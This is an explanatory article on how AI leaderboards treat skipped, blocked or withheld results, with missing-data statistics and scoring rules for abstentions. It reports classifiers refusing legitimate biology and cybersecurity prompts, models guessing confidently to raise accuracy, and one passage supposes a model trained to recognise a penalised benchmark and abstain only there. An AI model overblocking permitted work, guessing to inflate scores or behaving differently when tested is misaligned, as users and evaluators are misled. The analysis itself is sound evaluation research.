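# Comparing AI systems on leaderboards when models skip or withhold answers

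## How results go missing and why it matters

An AI leaderboard is a table that ranks models by how well they do on tests called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score on a benchmark is usually the percentage of items it gets right. A leaderboard that covers several benchmarks usually averages each model's percentages and sorts the models by that average. The ranking is based on the score matrix, a grid with one row per model and one column per benchmark.

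Most public score matrices are missing more than half their scores. Models decline some questions, test runs fail, nobody pays to run a given benchmark on a given model, and developers withhold some results. A leaderboard must still rank the models, and any way of handling the missing scores will favour some models over others. Developers with models on the leaderboard also decide whether many of the results are published.

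### Four kinds of gap

The smallest gap is an abstention, in which a model replies that it does not know the answer to an item or will not give one. Because the model received the item and responded, an abstention provides some information about the model. How many points an abstention should earn relative to a wrong answer is a separate scoring question.

Other items go missing for reasons outside the model's control, as when a content filter blocks the prompt, a connection drops, a run hits its time limit, or an evaluator throws the item out. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles hidden in fictional documents, logged these failures separately for 25 models on 600 items each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 14 items, because a filter on the provider's side stopped 585 and one connection failed. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on those 14 puzzles, but its score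 over all 600 was 0.023, the lowest in the table. Fourteen puzzles are too few to rank the model, though several were among the hardest in the set. Moonshot's Kimi K3 lost 157 items to connection failures and none to a filter. Eisner marks such scores as lower bounds and warns that a benchmark that counts refusals as failures is partly measuring filters.

The same problem reached the big commercial leaderboards in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Flagged prompts were either refused or answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports that refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions were so frequent that the testing firm ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports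 the effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when the fallback's answers were included, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures Fable 5's own accuracy on the full test, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts questions as wrong that the classifiers kept from reaching Fable 5.

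Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a widely used composite index, also let Opus 4.8 substitute on roughly 8% of the index's tasks and published the blended score. For the later Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports each score both with substitute models' help and with the tasks they helped on counted as failures. On SRE Bench, substitutes helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and counting those as failures lowers the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

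Smaller benchmarks have each settled on a convention of their own:

- *JMed48k* (2026), built on Japanese medical licensing exams, marks every refusal, unreadable answer, software error and missing item as wrong. Every model then has the same denominator, and none can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions.
- *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a generator of test tasks for AI agents, gives zero to a task that runs out of time.
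- *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when customers switch model versions, keeps refusals and cut-off answers in the denominator but takes out connection errors, and it retries those until they succeed.
- *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 models on repetitive writing, averages whatever outputs arrived.

The convention's effect depends on how many items are missing and how unevenly they are distributed. *SlopBench* lacks 232 outputs, or 1.15% of the total, but they all belong to three models, one of which has no output for six of the 27 chat scenarios. When the benchmark's makers rescored using only the scenarios that every model had completed, seven models in the middle of the table changed places, all within their published rank intervals, and the top and bottom stayed the same. This suggests that gaps of about 1% have little effect on the rankings, but it doesn't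 show that the same is true for a model that loses 585 of 600 items.

An evaluator can only choose a convention sensibly if the logs distinguish a filter's block from a model's own refusal. Some software now does this, including Inspect, the evaluation package from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Inspect records a block under a separate label, usually with the policy area that triggered it.

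A whole benchmark score can also be missing, which leaves an empty cell in the score matrix. One cause is withholding, where the developer has the result, or could obtain it, but doesn't publish it. There are many other causes, discussed below.

The last kind of gap arises when a developer tests many versions of a model in private and submits only the best. The other versions never get a row on the leaderboard, so counting empty cells won't reveal them. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite earlier work by Singh and colleagues, which found that Meta had tried 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release.

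### How empty the public tables are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried to collect the published benchmark scores for leading models. They started with a handful of recent releases, read every launch post, system card and technical report, added each competitor those documents mentioned, and then searched the main leaderboards for anything they had missed. The raw table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) held a score.

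They then merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. That left a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of cells filled. Requiring 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark raises the share of filled cells to 47.8%, but leaves only 41 models and 69 benchmarks. The empty cells are unevenly spread. Popular models are well covered on popular benchmarks, but newer models often come with results on different benchmarks from their predecessors, so two models of different ages may have few benchmarks in common.

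A broader collection is even emptier. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results cover 49,865 distinct pairs of a model and a benchmark, about 1.4% of the possible pairs. For 98.2% of the pairs with results, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Reliance on a single party also makes gaps more likely, since the cell stays blank if the only party that would have reported a score doesn't.

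Many missing scores have innocent causes. Benchmarks cost money to run. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 testing Fable 5 on just one, Humanity's Last Exam, and at that price no one will test a few hundred models on a few hundred benchmarks each. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki et al., 2023) lists other causes, including incomplete datasets, privacy restrictions on in-house data, and niche material that takes specialist knowledge to process. Some models also lack a feature that the benchmark requires. For example, a model that accepts only text cannot take a test made of images, so it has no score to withhold. Occasionally the tester declines to run the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms let the company keep prompts for 30 days and the foundation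 did not want to hand over its private questions.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing score is innocent or strategic. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no published GPQA Diamond score, although developers of comparable models report one. Perhaps no one ran the test, or perhaps someone ran it and kept the result private; public documents do not show which. Even knowing whether the test was run would be of limited help, since a developer that skips a test because it expects a bad result distorts the table as much as one that runs the test and withholds the score.

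### What one missing score does to an average

The table below shows the true scores of four imaginary models on four equally weighted benchmarks. The last column gives the mean a reader would compute if model B withheld its image score.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Knowledge | Images | True mean | Mean of reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 72 | 62 | 50 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
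| C | 60 | 55 | 50 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 45 | 40 | 60 | 48.75 | 48.75 |

A beats B on every benchmark, but B's three published scores average 70. If a leaderboard averages only the published scores, leaving out B's image result moves B into first place.

A short calculation gives the size of the error. Pick one of the four benchmarks at random. Let Y be B's true score on it, and let R be 1 if B reports that score and 0 if it does not. The true mean is E[Y], the average of Y. The average of R, E[R], is B's coverage, the share of benchmarks for which it has a score. The reported mean adds up the published scores and divides by how many there are, which is E[RY]/E[R]. Subtracting the true mean gives the bias:

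E[RY]/E[R] − E[Y] = (E[RY] − E[R]·E[Y]) / E[R] = Cov(R, Y) / E[R]

The covariance Cov(R, Y) is positive when reported scores tend to be higher than missing ones. For B, E[RY] is (80 + 70 + 60 + 0)/4 = 52.5, and E[R]·E[Y] is 0.75 × 60 = 45, so the covariance is 7.5. Dividing by E[R] gives 7.5/0.75 = 10 points, the difference between B's mean over all four scores (60) and its mean over the three reported scores (70).

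Survey statisticians have used this result for years, because people who answer a questionnaire often differ from those who don't. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes the bias as the correlation between responding and the answer, times the standard deviations of both, divided by the average chance of responding. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a closely related identity for self-selected data, which *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies to polling for the 2024 US presidential election. Because R is always 0 or 1, the formula for B splits into three factors: the correlation between R and Y, the standard deviation of Y, and the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is coverage. For B, their product is 0.926 × 18.7 × 0.577, which is again about 10.

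The split is useful because it separates coverage from selection, and coverage alone does not determine the bias. Withholding a score raises a model's reported mean only when that score is below the model's own average. If B had withheld its knowledge score of 60, which equals its true mean, its coverage would still be 75% and its reported mean would be exactly right. Withholding maths would have lowered its reported mean by 3.3 points, and withholding coding by 6.7. D would drop from 48.75 to 45 by leaving out images, its best subject.

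Low coverage raises the maximum possible bias. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the bias cannot exceed the product of the other two factors. At B's coverage of 75%, the maximum is 10.8 points, and B reaches most of that by hiding its worst result. For a model with average coverage, the maximum is about 1.8 standard deviations of its scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's filtered table and about 3.5 in their raw table. These limits don't show how large the bias usually is.

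The formula also has no term for intent. If B's image run had crashed and nobody had repeated it, the reported mean would still be 70. But knowing why a result is missing helps predict whether the covariance will be zero across many models, and statisticians have terms for this.

### Rubin's three categories

The standard classification of missing data goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it using a weighing scale as an example.

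Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when every value has the same chance of being absent, as when a weighing scale's batteries die and some readings are lost. On a leaderboard, a random fault might delete one of B's four scores. The error in B's average would then be +10, 0, −3.3 or −6.7 with equal probability. These errors average to zero, so there is no systematic bias, but with only four benchmarks, losing one score can still put B in the wrong place.

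A plausible real case is in Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, 181 lacked complete results. Kearns found no link between the gaps and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models. That check is sensible, but it cannot show that the missing scores themselves were ordinary, because it can only compare the gaps with recorded information.

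Data are missing at random (MAR) when the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst can observe. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface, but the analyst has a record of the surface. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports a gap of roughly this kind. The filter of the Chinese provider Z.ai rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts, and Moonshot's filter rejected prompts with 512 abstracts and most of those with 1,024. Shorter prompts passed. The evaluator knows the length and content of every prompt, answered or not, and can compare models at the lengths that passed. However, Z.ai's model has no answers at 1,024 abstracts, so any score at that length has to be extrapolated.

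Safety refusals are harder to classify. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as missing completely at random (MCAR), along with failures from slow connections and rate limits. Evidence from Anthropic's models goes against this. Vals AI saw a refusal rate near 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, and Eisner found that Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but accepted some of the same puzzles in prose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected its classifiers to block many legitimate biology requests and accepted this tradeoff. Refusals that follow topic and format so closely are at best missing at random (MAR), and only if the evaluator records each item's topic and format.

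Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for all the observed data. In the scale example, this means the scale fails more often under heavy objects. B's missing image score is MNAR if it was withheld because it was 30. Missing answers are also MNAR when a model tends to abstain on questions it would have got wrong.

Which methods are safe depends on the category. Rubin showed that Bayesian and likelihood methods, which fit a statistical model to the observed data, can ignore the cause of the gaps under MAR, provided the process that creates the gaps shares no parameters with the quantity of interest. Van Buuren notes that most simple fixes need the stronger MCAR assumption, and averaging the reported scores is one of the simplest. Under MNAR, neither simple fixes nor methods that ignore the cause of the gaps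 are safe.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) classifies public benchmark tables as missing not at random (MNAR) because researchers choose the datasets on which they report their methods. That seems right as a default, but the direction of the bias is much less clear. When the paper tried to estimate the selection from an archive of published results, eight of 13 fits failed, and the other five differed even in sign. The correlation between being reported and doing unexpectedly well was 0.87 for one pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation.

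When values are missing not at random (MNAR), van Buuren recommends either finding out more about why they are missing or working through what-if scenarios. Readers can do the second without the developer's cooperation. B's three published scores total 210 and A's four total 266, so B deserves first place only if its missing image score is above 56. Of the three models that reported an image score, only D scored that high.

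## Scoring items that a model declines

Most evaluators score abstentions by one of four rules. They mark the abstention as wrong, leave the item out of the calculation, give partial credit, or give no points for an abstention and deduct points for wrong answers. Under each rule, some policy for when to answer scores highest, and developers can train their models to follow it, so the choice of rule affects how models behave as well as how they rank.

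Let p be the probability that the model's best answer to an item is correct. Let c, w and a be the shares of a benchmark's items that the model gets right, gets wrong and abstains on, so c + w + a = 1. These rules cover only the model's own abstentions, since filter blocks and time-outs involve separate questions about reporting.

### Plain accuracy

Plain accuracy is c, the share of all items that the model gets right. A correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. The average gain from guessing on an item is p, the probability that the guess is correct.

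Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state a slightly stronger result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a grader scores every possible response 1 or 0 and always scores abstentions 0, then abstaining is never among the test-taker's best responses, whatever it believes about which answers are right. The simple argument above allows a tie when p = 0. The stronger result rules out that tie because every question has at least one response that earns 1 and only finitely many plausible responses. Some response must therefore have a nonzero chance of being right, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

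The best policy is therefore to answer everything, even by guessing blindly. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses blindly on those 40, gets about ten right and scores about 70%, give or take three points of luck, even though it has no more knowledge than the first.

Plain accuracy is still a fair rule if every model is told to guess, because they then all follow the same answering policy. It also suits tasks where a wrong answer does little harm, as when automatic tests reject bad code before anyone uses it. The comparison becomes unfair when some models abstain and others don't.

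### Accuracy on attempted items

The second rule ignores abstentions and divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts, giving c/(c + w). Another answer raises this ratio, on average, only if its p is higher than the model's current average. The model therefore scores highest by dropping its below-average items, then the items below the new average, and so on until only the answers with the highest p remain.

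Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer on 20 items, 70% sure on 30 and 20% sure on 50, and that these confidences are accurate. If it answers everything, it gets about 50 right and scores 50%. If it skips the hardest 50, it gets 40 right and scores 80%. If it answers only the easiest 20, it gets 19 right and scores 95%. It could even score 100% by answering a single question. The bias formula from the previous section applies here too, with R now standing for whether the model attempts an item and Y for whether its answer would be right.

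An evaluator can limit how much a model gains by skipping items by requiring a minimum answer rate. A model then scores best by answering exactly that share of the items, starting with those it is most confident about. If the minimum is high, it must guess on some of them again. Publishing the answer rate beside the accuracy also helps, but it gives readers no way to weigh one against the other.

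Some evaluators take the harmonic mean of c and accuracy on attempted items, which gives F = 2c/(1 + c + w). Answering one more item raises F whenever p is above F/2. A model with an F of 0.3 gains by answering any item it has more than a 15% chance of getting right, while the cutoff for a model with an F of 0.9 is 45%. The rule therefore encourages weaker models to guess more, and the cutoff never exceeds 50% for any model.

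### Abstention credit and error penalties

The third rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and some credit b for an abstention. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when p is greater than b. With a credit of 0.25, the model should answer whenever it is more than 25% sure.

The fourth rule gives an abstention 0 and takes off an error penalty L for each wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

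p − L(1 − p)

and this is positive when p(1 + L) > L. The confidence threshold is therefore

t = L/(1 + L), or equivalently L = t/(1 − t).

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9, respectively. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but this is a slip, since their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

The third and fourth rules are really the same rule on different scales. The penalised score is c − Lw. Add L to it and divide by 1 + L. Because 1 − w = c + a, the result is

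(c − Lw + L)/(1 + L) = (c + L(c + a))/(1 + L) = c + ta

which is the score under an abstention credit of t. Adding a constant and dividing by a positive number cannot change the order of the models, so a penalty of L and a credit of L/(1 + L) always produce the same ranking on a single benchmark.

Penalised scores and credit scores can produce different rankings once a leaderboard averages several benchmarks. Penalised scores run from −L to 1, and the gap between any two models is 1 + L times as wide as on the credit scale. If a leaderboard averages a benchmark that has a penalty of 9 with others that use plain accuracy, the penalised benchmark counts ten times as heavily as it would in credit form. Converting penalised scores to the credit form, c + ta, before averaging avoids this.

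Neither version is easy to game if the model's confidence estimates are accurate, because answering below the threshold or abstaining above it lowers the expected score. But a leaderboard can reintroduce the incentive to guess by raising negative scores to zero, because further wrong answers then don't lower the score of a model whose total would be negative anyway. Abstention credit can look odd to readers, because a program that replies "I don't know" to everything scores t. The same program scores 0 on the penalty scale, which is easier to interpret.

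### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test with k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k. Its average score under an error penalty is 1/k − L(k − 1)/k, which is zero when

L = 1/(k − 1).

That means a penalty of 1 for true-or-false questions, 1/3 for four options and 1/4 for five. The confidence threshold is then 1/k. If a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the corrected score also equals, on average, the number of answers known. In the example with 100 four-option questions, the guessing model gets about 70 right and 30 wrong, so it scores 70 − 30/3 = 60, the same as the model that abstained.

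Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers or given credit for blanks. The SAT, the American college admissions test, used to take off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. Kalai and colleagues also list the AMC mathematics competitions, India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, and earlier versions of the AP and GRE exams as tests that use or have used one of these methods. They note that the instructions for such exams include the marking scheme, so candidates can often work out when a guess is worthwhile.

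The correction removes the average gain only from blind guessing. A candidate who can rule out two of five options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly from the rest, and gains 1/3 − (1/4)(2/3) = 1/6 of a point on average by guessing. That may be fair in an exam, where partial knowledge deserves some credit, but a user of an AI system might not want an answer that is probably wrong.

The correction almost disappears on questions without options. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the Kalai paper, gives the example of a model that guesses a stranger's birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Treating the dates as 365 options gives a penalty of 1/364, which offsets the expected gain from random guessing but would hardly deter a model with even a weak hunch. To discourage wrong answers because of the harm they do, an evaluator needs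 a larger penalty, based on that harm rather than on the number of options.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the problem with SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions that each have one right answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The table shows both models' scores under several rules, along with the scores of an imaginary program that always abstains.

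| Rule | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Accuracy on attempted items | 46 | 24 | undefined |
| Abstention credit of 0.25 | 35 | 24 | 25 |
| Error penalty of 1/3 | 13 | −1 | 0 |
| Error penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |

Plain accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each error is penalized by L, o4-mini scores 0.24 − 0.75L and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 − 0.26L. The scores are equal when L = 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04, and any larger penalty puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, which is still a small penalty. A penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%.

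The threshold is so low because o4-mini gained very little from its extra answers. It attempted 51 more questions in every hundred than GPT-5-thinking-mini did, and got two more right and 49 more wrong. If the two models had learned the same facts, those extra answers were right 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. They may well not have, and estimating what each one has learned would take a statistical model of the skipped items. But to prefer o4-mini on these figures, a user would have to think that one additional correct answer outweighs more than 24 additional wrong ones.

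With a penalty of 1, the program that always abstains beats both models, because each wrong answer cancels a right one and both models gave more wrong answers than right ones. This is an awkward result for a leaderboard, since the program is useless. A model told about the penalty might have abstained more often, but that would need a separate test.

### How popular benchmarks treat abstentions

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks are scored. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. These cover science, reasoning, mathematics, instruction-following and software repair. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. An abstention can earn some credit on WildBench, but Kalai and colleagues think it may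 score lower under the grading instructions than a "fair" response that contains made-up facts.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks and dates from September 2025. It also understates the reward for guessing, because four of the ten, including Humanity's Last Exam, use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark confident wrong answers as correct.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that adding a few special benchmarks for hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers, won't fix the incentive to guess. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten benchmarks, nine that use plain accuracy and one that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, and a model has to use the same answering policy on all of them. If uncertain items are equally common on each, the average penalty is 0.1, and the model gains by answering anything it has more than a 9% chance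 of getting right. On the penalised benchmark alone, the threshold would be 50%. The paper instead proposes adding error penalties to mainstream benchmarks, such as SWE-bench.

A developer could get around part of this by training its model to recognise which benchmark it is taking and to abstain only on the penalised one. The average would then improve even though the model was no more careful with users.

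### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual recall that penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it for Artificial Analysis in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The firm removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already made public, and added new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

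Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score as its main result. The score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives no points for abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means the model gave as many correct answers as incorrect ones. The error penalty is therefore 1, which makes the confidence threshold 50%.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

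incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is the share of items the model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. In the notation used here, with partial answers counted as abstentions, it is w/(1 − c). Multiplying the rate by 1 − c gives the share of all items that the model gets wrong.

The two figures can be far apart. In the results available at the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, with its default fallback model switched on, had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. It didn't get 32% of the items right, which makes its hallucination rate about 22/32, or 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on about 5% of items.

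| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, share of all items | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

A reader who took Fable 5.1's rate to mean that 69% of its answers were false would overstate its errors threefold. The same caution applies to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published two weeks later, which gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, and ranks Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy. If Astra's accuracy were 65%, a rate of 59% would mean wrong answers on about 21% of all items. Even so, fourteen months after OpenAI called for leaderboards to stop rewarding guesses, its best model was still guessing on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. One possible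 explanation is that most benchmarks still reward guessing, but there could be others.

The hallucination rate has two faults as a ranking measure. A model that always abstains gets a perfect 0%, and the rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 items right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40, for a rate of 10/50, or 20%. If its successor correctly answers 30 of the skipped items and all other results stay the same, it has 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions, and its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%.

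The second fault affects the firm's main ranking. The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of nine evaluations, doesn't use the net score from AA-Omniscience. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.1 turned one abstention in every hundred items into a correct answer. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, adding 0.10 points to its Index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, an increase of 2.2 percentage points, which would subtract 0.11. Its Index score would fall by about 0.01 points even though it answered more items correctly and made no more mistakes.

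The loss is small, and because the published figures are rounded, the exact ones might show a tiny gain. In general, replacing an abstention with a correct answer lowers the Index score when w/(1 − c)² is above 2. The value is about 2.1 for Fable 5.1 and about 0.3 for Gemini 4 Carbon. So the problem affects models that are accurate but rarely abstain, and it could become more common as accuracy rises. Artificial Analysis could remove it by replacing the hallucination rate with w, the share of all items answered wrongly. With the same weights, the error penalty would then be 1/2 for every model, and a correct answer would always raise the score.

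### Who should choose the penalty

Almost any penalty puts the same model first on SimpleQA, but the order of two leading models on AA-Omniscience depends on the penalty's size. With a penalty of L, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22L and Gemini 4 Carbon scores roughly 58.6 − 4.6L, so they tie when L is about 0.54. Fable 5.1 leads by 61 to 57 when L is 1/3, and Carbon leads by 54 to 46 when L is 1, the value Artificial Analysis uses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience among the four evaluations that Carbon leads, but that lead depends on the firm's choice of L.

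The right penalty depends on what the user does with the answers. If a correct answer is worth U_c to the user, a wrong one U_w and an abstention U_a, then

L = (U_a − U_w)/(U_c − U_a).

Suppose a mechanic asks a model for part numbers. A correct answer saves 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 30, and an abstention neither saves nor wastes time, so L is 30/10 = 3 and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If the ordering system rejects wrong numbers at once, so that the mechanic loses only a minute, L falls to 0.1 and the threshold to 9%. If an abstention wastes 5 minutes in the first case, L becomes 25/15, or about 1.7, and the threshold drops to about 63%. The same mechanic could therefore reasonably want different penalties at different times.

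Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but think this is impractical for a benchmark because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They propose that the evaluator pick a few thresholds, possibly at random, and state them in each question's instructions. A model can then adjust its caution to the stated threshold, so one model could be the best at every threshold. Otherwise a model has to use a single level of caution, and only a perfect model could be best for everybody. The argument is sound, but it relies on models following the stated threshold and doesn't settle which thresholds should count towards the final ranking.

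Developers are badly placed to set the penalty for wrong answers on a public leaderboard because they gain from choosing one that suits their own models. A higher penalty favours cautious models over those that rarely abstain. In OpenAI's own example, the penalty it argues for favours its newer model over its older one. The leaderboard's operator has less at stake but no special knowledge of how much an error would harm a given reader.

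The operator can avoid most of the problem by publishing c, w and a for every model, so that readers can apply their own penalty. Each model's score is a straight line in L, so any two models change places at most once as L increases. If one model has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, it wins at every penalty. Otherwise the order changes at

L = (c₁ − c₂)/(w₁ − w₂)

and a reader needs to know only whether errors cost more or less than that. When the leaderboard also needs a single headline number, the operator should fix L before seeing the results and apply it to every model.

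Even a well-chosen L penalizes all wrong answers equally. A date that is off by one day loses as many points as one that is off by a century. Kalai and colleagues call the split into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", because errors differ in size and models can express degrees of doubt. Evaluators can set a larger penalty for items that are more dangerous to get wrong, but they then have to defend a separate judgement for each kind of item.

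## Telling models the penalty and checking that they respond

If an evaluator deducts points for wrong answers without telling the model, the score measures how cautious the model is by default, meaning how often it abstains without knowing the penalty. It doesn't show whether the model could be more careful if told.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the preprint discussed above, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt. They call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions are scored, and "closed rubric" if not. Their wording, reproduced in Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), appears in square brackets after the question. For a 75% threshold, it includes "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by "Abstention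 is scored at 75% correct". When errors carry no penalty, it reads "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

Telling a model the scoring rule makes the test less like ordinary use, because users rarely give a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A test that doesn't tell the model the rule is therefore a better guide to what most users will get. Telling the model the rule tests whether it can adjust when a user does give a threshold.

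### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers the question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. If the prompt forbids abstaining, the model picks the better of its two answers instead.

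The table gives the scores for penalties of 0 and 1. The first number in each cell is the score for the model alone, and the second is the score with the mitigation.

| Model | Hidden, L = 0 | Hidden, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
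| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

When the scoring rule is hidden and has no penalty, the score is plain accuracy, and the mitigation lowers each model's score by 3 to 13 points. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore leave it out. When the rule is stated, the mitigation raises every model's score at every penalty, so Kalai and colleagues argue that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt such methods.

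These results are a good argument for penalising errors, but weaker support for open rubrics, which tell models the penalty. The mitigation also raises scores under a hidden penalty of 1, for all four models. At a stated penalty of 0, the mitigated model never abstains, so its gain comes from having a second try. Showing that it helps to state the penalty requires comparing each model alone under hidden and stated rules.

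Subtracting each model's hidden score at L = 1 from its accuracy gives the share of questions it got wrong. The questions it got neither right nor wrong are the ones it skipped. By default, Claude Opus 4.5 skipped about 33% of the questions, and the other three models skipped between 1% and 7%. When all four models were prompted to guess, Opus gained nine points of accuracy and none of the others gained more than one. GPT-5's lead over Opus shrank from 12 points to 4, so about two-thirds of the original lead came from GPT-5 guessing more often.

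The same thing happened when Kalai and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. By default, GPT-5-mini still answered fewer questions correctly than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) and skipped far more (63.2% against 2.6%). When told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, reversing their order. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were correct, which suggests that it had mostly been skipping questions it would have got wrong.

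Stating a penalty of 1 also changes the order. Grok 4 rises from last place to second, and Opus falls from second place to last. A stated penalty gives models that usually guess a chance to withhold answers instead. Kalai and colleagues warn that they used default settings and did not equalise costs, so this isn't a reliable ranking of the four models, all of which now have successors.

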